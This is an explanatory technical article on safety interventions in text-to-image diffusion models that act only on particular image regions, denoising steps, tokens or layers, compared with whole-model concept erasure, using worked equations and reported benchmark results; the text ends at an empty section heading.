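# Safety interventions limited to particular image regions, denoising steps, tokens or layers of a generative model

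## What does it mean to localize a safety intervention?

Text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture, and they can produce nudity, gore or close copies of a living artist's style. Developers can respond by changing the whole model, a change that applies across the whole image and at every stage of its generation. They can also use a local intervention, which acts only on certain regions of the image, stages of generation, words of the prompt or layers of the network.

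*SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a picture that is unsafe in only one region. The prompt describes an artist washing in a hot spring among snowy mountains. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available model, rendered the scene but made the bather explicit, though the prompt never mentioned nudity. An operator could refuse to show the picture, but the user would get nothing. Rewriting the prompt produced a fully clothed artist taking photographs instead of bathing. A fine-tuned model, whose weights had been changed by further training, produced a different-looking person. Changing only the unsafe region kept both the scene and the person. Zhang and colleagues developed this last method and chose the example themselves, so it illustrates the options but does not rank them. An operator could also intervene at only some stages of generation or in only some layers,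 but understanding those options requires knowing how the model works.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from a random start. Stable Diffusion follows the design published in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A text encoder first converts the prompt into a text embedding, a list of vectors with one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The sampler then fills a latent, which is a compressed grid that represents the image, with random numbers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent of 64 by 64 cells represents an image of 512 by 512 pixels, so each cell covers a patch eight pixels wide.

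A denoising network reads the latent, the step number and the text embedding, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The sampler removes some of that noise, which completes one denoising step, and runs the network again on the result. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps per picture. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Developers train the network on images to which they have added known noise, reducing the squared difference between that noise and the network's prediction.

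Two features of this process make local intervention possible. First, each position in the latent corresponds to a position in the picture, so a mask (a grid of values between 0 and 1) can confine a change to one area. Second, an unfinished picture exists at every step, so a safeguard can act before the harmful content is complete. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) observed in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that the early steps, those near the noisy start, already fix the layout of the image. Unsafe content may likewise have a critical window, a short stretch of steps that determines whether it appears.

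### Guidance

Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen all strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they sometimes replaced the description with an empty "null" token, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. At each step the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

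$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding, $\varnothing$ is the null token, and $\epsilon(\cdot)$ is the network's noise prediction, a grid the same size as the latent. The guidance scale is $\omega$, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the prediction the sampler uses.

Suppose the network predicts 0.20 in one cell without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At a scale of 7.5, the value Kil and colleagues use, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. A scale of 0 ignores the prompt, and a scale of 1 returns the prediction with the prompt, 0.30. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that above 1, the model also moves away from its unguided prediction. Ho and Salimans write the rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)$, so their $w$ is one less than the scale here.

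A safeguard can turn the same arithmetic around. It computes a noise prediction for a description of the harmful content, $h$, and subtracts the push towards it:

$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{safe}} = \hat{\epsilon} - \gamma \odot [\epsilon(z_t, h) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and $\gamma$ is a grid of weights. If the harmful description gives 0.24 in our cell and the weight there is 5, the safeguard subtracts 5 × 0.04 and the prediction drops from 0.95 to 0.75. Whether the intervention is local depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is the same constant in every cell at every step, the safeguard steers the whole image throughout denoising. Setting $\gamma$ to zero outside a mask limits the steering to one region, and setting it to zero outside a range of steps limits the steering to those steps.

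### Cross-attention and the map for each word

Guidance works on the network's output. To act on particular words or layers, or to find out where a mask should go, developers have to look inside, and the part they look at most is cross-attention, the operation that brings the text into the image. Each image position $i$ produces a vector called a query. Each text token $j$ produces a key and a value. Stacking the queries into a matrix $Q$ and the keys into a matrix $K$ gives

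$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The product measures how well each query matches each key, and the softmax turns every row into weights that sum to 1. Position $i$ then receives an average of the values, weighted by its row. The entry $M_{ij}$ is therefore how strongly position $i$ draws on word $j$. Take the column for one word, lay it out on the image grid, and the result is a cross-attention map for that word. In a picture of a bear and a bird, Hertz and colleagues found that the pixels of the bear drew on the word "bear".

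So a safeguard can use the map for "naked" to find nudity if the prompt contains that word, but the hot-spring prompt doesn't. Kil and colleagues get around this by supplying their own keywords, such as "naked body", and checking which positions respond.

Each word also has more than one map, because the network repeats attention in many layers, and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries and keys, before merging their results. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, one denoising step produces $L \times H$ maps for every token. The heatmap that highlights the bear is an average of these maps.

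### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Early Stable Diffusion models use a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image grid and then expands it again. Its cross-attention layers bring in the text, while its self-attention layers relate image positions to each other. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1 use a multimodal diffusion transformer, which joins text and image tokens into one sequence and applies a single attention operation to all of them. In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examine Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens. Its attention matrix has four blocks: image to image, text to text, image to text, and text to image. Unlike in a U-Net, where information flows only from text to image, the text tokens in the transformer also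 change as the image forms.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for safety. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Concepts Lie Within?* that many techniques built on the U-Net's separate cross-attention cannot transfer effectively, although they treat the block in which image positions attend to text tokens as equivalent to the old cross-attention. Kil and colleagues moved their method to Stable Diffusion 3 by rewriting only the part that reads the attention maps and retuning the settings. On harmful prompts, the average share of images that stayed on topic without a full violation rose from 41.2 to 65.0 percent. Zhang and Chen's claim therefore looks too strong for methods that only read the maps.

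Attention maps need more care in diffusion transformers. Shin and colleagues found them more accurately placed than a U-Net's but noisier as models grew, so they drew their masks for Flux.1 from the best five of its 57 blocks. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, got sharper maps by comparing the outputs of the attention layers instead of using the attention weights. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues that the fixed template tokens around a user's words also store meaning. If so, a map of the user's words alone can miss some of it.

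### Four kinds of locality

A local intervention can be narrow in four ways, and most methods combine two or more.

- Region: the change applies where a mask is above zero. SafeCtrl blends ordinary attention output with a "safe" version in this way.
- Step: the change applies during some denoising steps only. Kil and colleagues switch their guidance on once the model's predictions start to align with a harmful concept.
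- Token: the change applies to chosen words of the prompt, or to chosen tokens of the output in models that generate text or images token by token.
- Layer: the change applies to chosen layers, or more finely to chosen attention heads or internal features.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) labels each component by step, layer and head, with a subscript for the token. A safeguard can target particular steps, layers, heads or tokens, in any combination. The safeguard in *What Concepts Lie Within?* weakens attention to tokens that it scores as risky, and does so more readily in the heads most sensitive to risky content, so it is local in token and layer.

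### Where a change is applied and where it ends up

Limiting an intervention to particular image regions, denoising steps, tokens or layers does not guarantee that its effect will be local. Hertz and colleagues point out that adding "white" to "dog" in a prompt often changes the dog's shape, and that changing a single word can produce a completely different image.

With layers, too, where to make the edit and which output to target are separate choices. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) retrained only the first block of the text encoder, pushing that block's output for nudity-related prompts towards random vectors. This nearly eliminated explicit output, but it also weakened the match between ordinary captions and their pictures, lowering the CLIP score (explained below) from 0.310 to 0.187.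 They attribute the drop to early layers holding basic features that many concepts share. They therefore kept the updates in the first block but aimed the training objective at the output of the last block, where the meaning of the whole prompt has come together.

Changes made inside a region mask also spread outside it. Zhang and colleagues write that SafeCtrl leaves safe areas "entirely untouched", but this can be strictly true only of the output of the layer where the blending happens. The next layers mix positions again, and the next denoising step starts from the altered latent. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that in diffusion transformers the modules other than attention process each token separately, so it is attention that carries a change from one region to another.

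A mask also doesn't show how an intervention affects other pictures. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) used GLoCE, an existing region-based method, to erase one dog breed, the Bluetick. Accuracy on other breeds fell from 100 to 73.6 percent. Their own method, designed to protect such neighbours, reached 75.9 percent, which is not much better in this case. It is also less local than its name suggests, because its first stage edits the attention to every token, which the team found more reliable than editing the target's tokens alone.

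### Changing weights or changing only the sampling

A safeguard can change a model's weights, the numbers set by training, or leave them alone. If it changes them, the change is saved in the model file and copied with it. A sampling-only method keeps the original weights and intervenes while the image is being generated, so an operator can adjust it for each request, but anyone who holds the weights can run them without the safeguard. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can send prompts but cannot tamper with the model or its defences. Sampling-only methods can also be slow. The one from Kil and colleagues takes about 5.3 times as long per image as the unguarded model.

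Whether an intervention alters the model's weights is independent of whether it is local. Lee and colleagues alter weights in a single block, while a safeguard can steer every cell at every step without altering any. The label "training-free" doesn't show whether weights change because, as Lee and colleagues observe, some methods with that label rewrite weights using a formula. SafeCtrl does require training, but it trains an add-on module and keeps the original model frozen.

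### The usual measures

Five measures recur in the experiments, and each has a gap.

- I2P is a set of 4,703 real-world prompts on subjects such as violence, self-harm and sex. Many of them are weak tests: in a subset of 931, Lee and colleagues report a nudity rate of only 24.8 percent for an unguarded model.
- NudeNet is an image classifier that detects nudity. It can flag swimwear and pass an image that has collapsed into noise, and its counts depend on a threshold, which Shi and colleagues set at 0.6 and Kil and colleagues at 0.8.
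- Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, written to get past a safeguard, that still yield the forbidden content. Lower is safer, but only against the attacks that somebody tried.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of a reference batch; lower means closer. On harmless captions it misses damage elsewhere: in the tests by Zhang and colleagues for SafeCtrl, an erasure method called AC scored 14.1 on everyday captions, slightly better than the original model's 14.9, and 129.3 on I2P.
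- CLIP score rates how well a picture matches its prompt, using a model trained to pair images with captions; higher is better. On an unsafe prompt a lower score is ambiguous, since it can mean a spoiled picture or the successful removal of what the prompt asked for.

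## What is lost when a safety edit acts everywhere?

Local interventions compete with older methods that act on every part of every picture. Researchers developed the best known of these in 2022 and 2023, and newer methods are still compared with them. For example, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses two of them, ESD and UCE, as baselines. Both perform concept erasure, which changes a model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content.

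### Fine-tuning a concept away

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, trains a model to steer itself away from a concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, kept a frozen copy of the original network and asked it for two noise predictions, one for the name of the concept, $h$, and one for the empty prompt. They then trained the new network to give this answer whenever it receives the name:

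$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t, h) \leftarrow \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, h) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

If the original network predicts 0.20 in one cell for the empty prompt and 0.24 for the concept, then at a strength $\eta$ of 1 the new network is trained to predict 0.16. Training takes 1,000 updates and needs no image dataset, because the model generates its own examples.

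"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" presents two versions of its method, ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u changes the other weights and acts regardless of the prompt. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some features of other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those styles mostly unchanged. The paper uses ESD-u for nudity because the erasure needs to work even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the I2P prompts, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

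Erasing one kind of object also made the model worse at generating others. When ESD-u erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, a classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6 percent of its images, down from 78.2 percent, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasing the French horn did the most damage, lowering recognition of the others to 49.4 percent. In models edited to remove nudity, strengthening the edit by raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 percent, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent.

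### Rewriting the attention weights

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, skips the training. In cross-attention, a matrix $W$ turns each text embedding into a key or a value. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the old matrix with the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

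The first sum covers the concepts to erase, $E$. It pulls the output for each one towards what the old matrix gave for a substitute $c_i^{*}$, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for "nudity". The second sum holds the outputs for a list of protected concepts, $P$, in place. The best $W$ has a closed-form solution, so an edit takes less than a minute. The output for a concept on neither list can shift if its embedding overlaps with those of the erased concepts.

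On the same ten objects, UCE reduced recognition of the erased object to 2.6 percent without reducing recognition of the others. It was less effective on nudity, which it cut by 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD-u. It also performed much worse as the number of erased artists grew. Erasing 100 artists left FID on everyday captions close to the original 14.49, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40, even though the team had put the remaining artists on the protected list. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes such edits as efficient but inconsistent at preserving unrelated features.

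### Negative prompting

Negative prompting leaves the weights alone. Image models handle negation badly, and Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a request for a gentleman "without a mustache", which almost always produces a mustache. Users therefore list unwanted things on a second line. In a common version, the sampler puts the prediction for that line where the empty-prompt prediction would normally go:

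$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, h) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, h)]$$

With values of 0.30 for the prompt and 0.24 for the unwanted content, and a guidance scale $\omega$ of 7.5, the safety edit gives 0.24 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.24) = 0.69, while the unguarded model gives 0.95. The sampler applies this calculation at every position and every step.

Koulischer and colleagues object to the constant scale used in negative prompting. Guidance towards a description is strongest when the picture is far from matching it. Negative prompting reverses the sign but keeps that pattern, so it acts strongly when the picture looks nothing like the unwanted content and needs no correction. In a one-dimensional test where they knew the exact answer, negative prompting failed completely, though they caution that it may not fail as badly on real images. They prefer guidance that gets stronger as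 the unwanted content becomes more likely.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, took an early step towards locality by making the push conditional. Their unsafe description $h$ is a list of twenty terms, from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "cruelty". The sampler computes a third noise prediction for this list and subtracts a safety term $g_t$ inside the usual guidance rule:

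$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - g_t]$$

$$g_t = \mu_t \odot [\epsilon(z_t, h) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)] + s_m \nu_t$$

The grid $\mu_t$ decides where the push applies. For each element of the latent,

$$\mu_t = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, h)|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, h) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

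The published equation has "max" in place of "min", but the surrounding text describes a scale clipped at 1, which only "min" produces. The safety scale $s_S$ is so large that $\mu_t$ is nearly always 0 or 1. At a scale of 1,000, $\mu_t$ falls between 0 and 1 only if the two predictions differ by less than 0.001.

Two further controls act over time. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, the sampler leaves out $g_t$ so that the composition can form undisturbed. The momentum $\nu_t$ is a running average of past safety terms, updated as $\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,g_t$. It starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. It strengthens the push on elements that repeatedly require correction.

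The element from before has predictions of 0.20 for the empty prompt, 0.30 for the user's prompt and 0.24 for the unsafe list. With the Medium preset, after the warm-up and ignoring momentum for now, the difference 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 is above the threshold of 0.01, so $\mu$ is 0 and the result stays at 0.95. If another element has the same first two predictions but an unsafe prediction of 0.34, the difference is −0.04, which is below the threshold, so $\mu$ is 1. The safety term is then 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14, which is larger than the prompt's term of 0.10, and the result falls to 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.14) = −0.10.

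Schramowski and colleagues tested their four presets on I2P, counting an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. They also measured FID on everyday captions.

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ / $\beta_m$ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% | – |
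| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 / – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

The Weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but can leave nudity in a picture that looks like an oil painting. Medium tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and Strong and Max add progressively more clothing. The 9 percent still flagged at Max may be mostly false alarms, since one of the classifiers often flags harmless images.

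Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompting removes less unsafe content than their method. Their figures support this for the Strong and Max settings, but Medium does no better than a negative prompt. Most people are likely to encounter Medium, because it matches the default scale, warm-up and threshold in the *Diffusers documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used software library. Medium's advantage is that it can leave more of the original picture intact.

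### Why the threshold localizes only weakly

The threshold test compares two numbers at a time and uses no information about objects or regions, so the elements it selects need not follow the outline of a body or a weapon. A latent of 64 by 64 cells holds four numbers per cell, so the sampler makes 16,384 separate comparisons at each step. It can apply the safety edit to one number in a cell and not to the other three.

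The test also depends on the sign of the difference, which has little to do with safety. If the second element above were mirrored, the prompt would lower the prediction from 0.20 to 0.10 and the unsafe list would lower it to 0.06. The prompt would move the prediction towards the unsafe content as strongly as before, but the difference, 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, would be above the threshold, so the sampler would do nothing. The sampler also pushes some elements when the prompt is harmless. With a threshold of zero, it will push roughly half of them if the prompt's predictions fall below the unsafe ones about as often as above them.

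Momentum makes the edit even less selective, because the sampler adds it whether or not an element passes the threshold test. With the Medium settings, a safety term of 0.14 at one step adds about 0.025 to the next, even if the element then fails the test. The Max preset is barely selective, because its threshold of 1.0 lets almost every element through and it has no warm-up. Schramowski and colleagues observe that Max often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does. The warm-up is the more dependable of the two limits because it keeps the safety edit out of the early steps.

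### Damage to related concepts

Whole-model edits mostly damage concepts close to the one they target. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) call this semantic disruption in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*. One of their examples uses SafeCLIP, a text encoder that its developers retrained to avoid unsafe content. When prompted for a chef slicing meat, a model with this encoder left out both the knife and the meat.

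To measure the effect, they asked a chatbot for ten harmless phrases close to each of seven unsafe categories. They then checked how far each edit moved these phrases, or the images made from them, towards what the model produces for an empty prompt. Their introduction reports shifts of up to 32 percent, but the highest figure for any category in their results is 22.5 percent. The averages are 13.5 percent for UCE, 13.8 percent for an erasure method called Receler and 17.5 percent for SafeCLIP. For Receler and SafeCLIP, the harmless phrases moved slightly further on average than the unsafe concepts.

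This is a harsh test because many of the phrases are figures of speech built on violent or sexual words, such as "killer instincts" and "burning desire", so an edit aimed at violence would almost certainly affect them. Vice and colleagues also give Safe Latent Diffusion a disruption score of zero because it leaves the weights unchanged, but a sampling rule can still alter harmless pictures. FID rises with every preset in the table above, and when Gandikota and colleagues ran the method as a comparison for ESD, they got 18.71 for Medium and 25.29 for Max, both worse than its developers' values. Schramowski and colleagues defend the method by noting that people in their user study slightly preferred the guarded images.

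In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with ordinary objects. They wrote 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", arranged in a hierarchy from "vehicle" down to "car" and "red car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and checked whether each image contained what the prompt asked for. For concepts that the edit should have preserved, accuracy fell from about 92 percent to about 67 percent with UCE, the best of the six, and to about 54 percent with ESD. Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the erased one. Attributes could also move to the wrong object. For example, after the team erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

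UCE lost 25 points here but showed no such loss on the ten objects, probably because those objects, among them a church, a parachute and a fish, have little in common, while Saha and colleagues included buses when they erased cars. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also found damage to closely related concepts. For example, erasing "koala" spoiled pictures of tree kangaroos. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, trace much of the harm to edits that don't separate what is distinctive about the target from what it shares with similar concepts. Many evaluations would miss this harm because, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes, most benchmarks concentrate on how strongly a method erases and provide little information on whether similar concepts survive.

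### The case for acting everywhere

A whole-model edit doesn't have to detect or locate unsafe content, which is useful because the prompts that produce such content often give no obvious sign of it. A toxicity filter flagged only 1.5 percent of the I2P prompts, yet Schramowski and colleagues found that 39 percent of the images generated from the I2P prompts were inappropriate. A safeguard triggered by suspicious words would rarely activate on such prompts, and one that relies on a mask fails when the mask misses the unsafe region. Some content, such as an artist's style, covers the whole image and has no boundary to locate.

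Editing the weights also doesn't slow down image generation, while Safe Latent Diffusion needs three noise predictions per step instead of two. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that nobody could circumvent ESD even with access to the weights, because the edit is part of the model file.

When Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle", its members still appeared in more than 80 percent of cases. Listing more words for the target doesn't solve this problem. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the erasure method ESD longer and longer lists of words for nudity. The extra words soon stopped improving the erasure, and image quality got worse.

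## How can a model find an unsafe region and change only that region as it generates?

Region-based methods detect where unsafe content is appearing as the picture forms, turn the detection into a mask, and blend a safer computation into the masked positions. The ordinary computation continues everywhere else. By contrast, the whole-model edits above don't use the location of the harm in the picture, and Safe Latent Diffusion compares numbers without regard to objects.

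SafeCtrl, the method in the hot-spring example, has the plainest version of the blend. Let $Z$ be the normal output of a cross-attention layer, $Z'$ a safe version of that output and $M$ the mask. The layer then passes on

$$Z_{\text{new}} = Z \odot (1 - M) + Z' \odot M$$

Take a 4 by 4 grid with one number at each position, where a real layer may hold several hundred. A figure stands in the two middle columns:

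$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&2&2\\ 2&6&6&2\\ 2&8&8&2\\ 2&8&8&2 \end{pmatrix} \quad Z' = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&4&4&1\\ 1&3&3&1\\ 1&3&3&1 \end{pmatrix} \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0.5&0.5&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The blend gives

$$Z_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&2&2\\ 2&5&5&2\\ 2&3&3&2\\ 2&3&3&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the four positions where the mask is 1, the safe value of 3 replaces the 8. Where the mask is 0.5, the layer averages 6 and 4 to get 5. The background stays at 2 because the mask is 0 there, although the safe version would have lowered it to 1.

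Methods differ in how they draw $M$, what they put inside it, and whether they blend inside the network or on its final noise prediction.

### Drawing the mask

The attention map of an ordinary word is a poor detector of unsafe regions. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped attention to the words "nude person" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the map also highlighted parts of the background and a cat. They attributed the cat's activation to the broad meaning of "nude", which can also describe an animal without clothes.

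To fix this, Li and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained the embedding of those words. They used only eight generated images, five with nudity and three without, in styles that included sculpture, painting and photography. Some showed cats and dogs, so that the embedding would learn to ignore them. A segmentation tool masked the exposed skin, leaving out faces and hair, and the safe images got masks of all zeros. Training then adjusted the embedding until its attention map matched the masks at every denoising step. They read the map only from layers with grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32, because they found the 64 by 64 layers too noisy. Each position in the layers they used covers a patch 32 or 16 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image, so the resulting mask starts out coarse.

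SafeCtrl also learns its own tokens for unsafe concepts. It combines their cross-attention map with a self-attention map to bring in spatial context. Because the raw mask $M_t$ flickers from step to step, Zhang and colleagues smooth it over time:

$$\bar{M}_t = 0.3\,\bar{M}_{t-1} + 0.7\,M_t$$

If the detector misses a position whose smoothed value is 1, the value drops to 0.3, which weakens the intervention there without switching it off. If the detector misses it again at the next step, the value drops to 0.09.

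*Concept Replacer* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, trains a separate concept localizer on a few labelled examples and runs it during denoising. The localizer duplicates the U-Net. SafeCtrl avoids this duplication by reusing features that the original network has already computed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy of such masks on cars, faces and horses because they had no large set of unsafe images with pixel-level outlines. They divided the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover. SafeCtrl scored 72.1 percent on cars, 78.3 on faces and 65.7 on horses, while Concept Replacer scored 69.3, 78.1 and 64.3. The gains are small, and the test is a weak substitute for one on unsafe images, because a threatening pose or a gory atmosphere may lack the definite outline that a horse has.

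Researchers also disagree somewhat about how early a mask becomes usable. In the SafeCtrl tests, mask accuracy stayed low through the noisy early steps, rose sharply towards the end and settled in roughly the last fifth of the process, so Zhang and colleagues apply suppression mainly in the late steps. Li and colleagues found that the map from a single step could be enough, and they start guiding after 5 of 50 steps. If masks become usable only late, the composition is already fixed by then, and the safeguard can add clothes to a figure more easily than it can change the pose.

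Even starting guidance early is too late for some images. Li and colleagues found that most of the nudity they could remove appeared late in denoising, but some prompts reproduced unsafe images that the model had memorized. Those images formed within the first few steps, and guidance after that had little effect.

### What goes inside it

Concept Replacer fills the target region with a substitute named in a second prompt. It runs cross-attention with both the user's prompt and the substitute's, and uses the substitute's output only where the localizer has found the target. The substitute may not suit the scene. In one comparison, a figure in a garden ended up wearing pajamas.

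SafeCtrl computes $Z'$ from the user's own prompt instead of a named substitute, using a second set of key and value projections. Zhang and colleagues trained these projections with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of examples in which one is preferred. Each pair contained a safe and an unsafe image, and training made the model better at denoising the safe one and worse at denoising the unsafe one, relative to a frozen copy. The training images don't need outlines of the unsafe region, because the mask is used only during generation. In the published examples, SafeCtrl turned a gun into a toy and a ghost into a snowman.

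On the I2P prompts, SafeCtrl reduced NudeNet detections from 586 to 55, while Concept Replacer left 126, according to the August 2025 version of the SafeCtrl paper. SafeCtrl runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the paper's counts for three other erasure methods, UCE, FMN and MACE, are identical to counts published elsewhere for version 1.4. Unguarded version 1.4 produces 743 detections, so those methods probably started from a higher baseline. MACE's 111 remaining detections would be 15 percent of 743, against 9 percent of 586 for SafeCtrl, so SafeCtrl still leads, but by less than in the raw counts.

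Detect-and-Guide subtracts guidance towards unsafe content, as Safe Latent Diffusion does, rather than computing a second attention output. It uses the mask to decide where to subtract and how strongly. The base weight grows with the area of the detected figure, from 0.1 for a region that fills a fiftieth of the picture to 1 for one that fills a fifth. The method then multiplies that weight by between 1 and 5 according to the attention value. (The printed formula again has "max" where the stated range requires "min".) If more than 80 percent of the grid passes the editing threshold, the method assumes that no object has formed yet and does nothing at that step.

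Li and colleagues generated four images for each of 931 sexual prompts from I2P. Detections fell from 1,070 to 86, a removal rate of 92 percent. Without the area factor, the rate rose to 97 percent, but pictures for harmless captions differed more from the unguarded model's own images, with FID between the two sets rising from 23.68 to 38.62. Without the attention factor, the rate fell to 54 percent and FID to 15.94. Even with a mask in place, the strength settings that removed more also changed the harmless pictures more.

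### Letting each position decide

Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do without a separate detector. Their method, GLoCE, attaches a small module to the outputs of the network's layers. Each image position has a feature vector $X$, and the module replaces it with

$$f(X) = (1 - s(X))\,X + s(X)\,(PX + b)$$

This is the same blend as SafeCtrl's, except that the mask value $s(X)$ comes from the position's own features:

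$$s(X) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\lVert V^{\top}(X - \beta)\rVert^2 - \gamma)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. To erase one celebrity, Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to the average features for "a celebrity" and $V$ to the main direction in which the target's features differ from that average. The squared length then measures how much of the target's distinctive features a position contains. The threshold $\gamma$ is the average peak score for similar people plus a margin. The slope $\alpha$ is so steep that $s(X)$ works almost as a switch. In the celebrity experiments, $s(X)$ rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as the score goes from 0.0025 below the threshold to 0.0025 above it.

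Where the gate opens, $P$ and $b$ erase the target. The matrix $P$ removes the 16 main directions of variation in the target's features, then keeps only what lies along two main directions of a substitute, such as "a person". The offset $b$ moves the target's average onto the substitute's average. The change is "low-rank" because it uses few directions, which also keeps the module lightweight. All the values come from a few generated images, without gradient training.

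Lee and colleagues tested GLoCE on prompts that name two celebrities when the model should forget only one, the case where locality matters most. After they erased 50 celebrities, a face classifier recognized the erased person in 1.2 percent of the pictures and the companion in 95.2 percent. UCE removed the erased person completely but left the companion recognizable in only 20.7 percent. With MACE, which fine-tunes the model, the classifier recognized the erased person in 9.5 percent and the companion in 81.8 percent. On I2P, GLoCE reduced nudity detections from 743 to 8.

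The gate's margin controls the trade-off between erasing the target and preserving the rest of the image. With Lee and colleagues' smallest margin, the gate opened too readily, and recognition of the companion fell to 80.2 percent. Their largest margin preserved the companion in 97.8 percent of cases, but the erased person reappeared in 6.5 percent. This kind of gate also depends on the target having features that its neighbours lack, which helps explain why erasing the Bluetick with GLoCE damaged other dog breeds.

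### Example-Based Spatial Guidance

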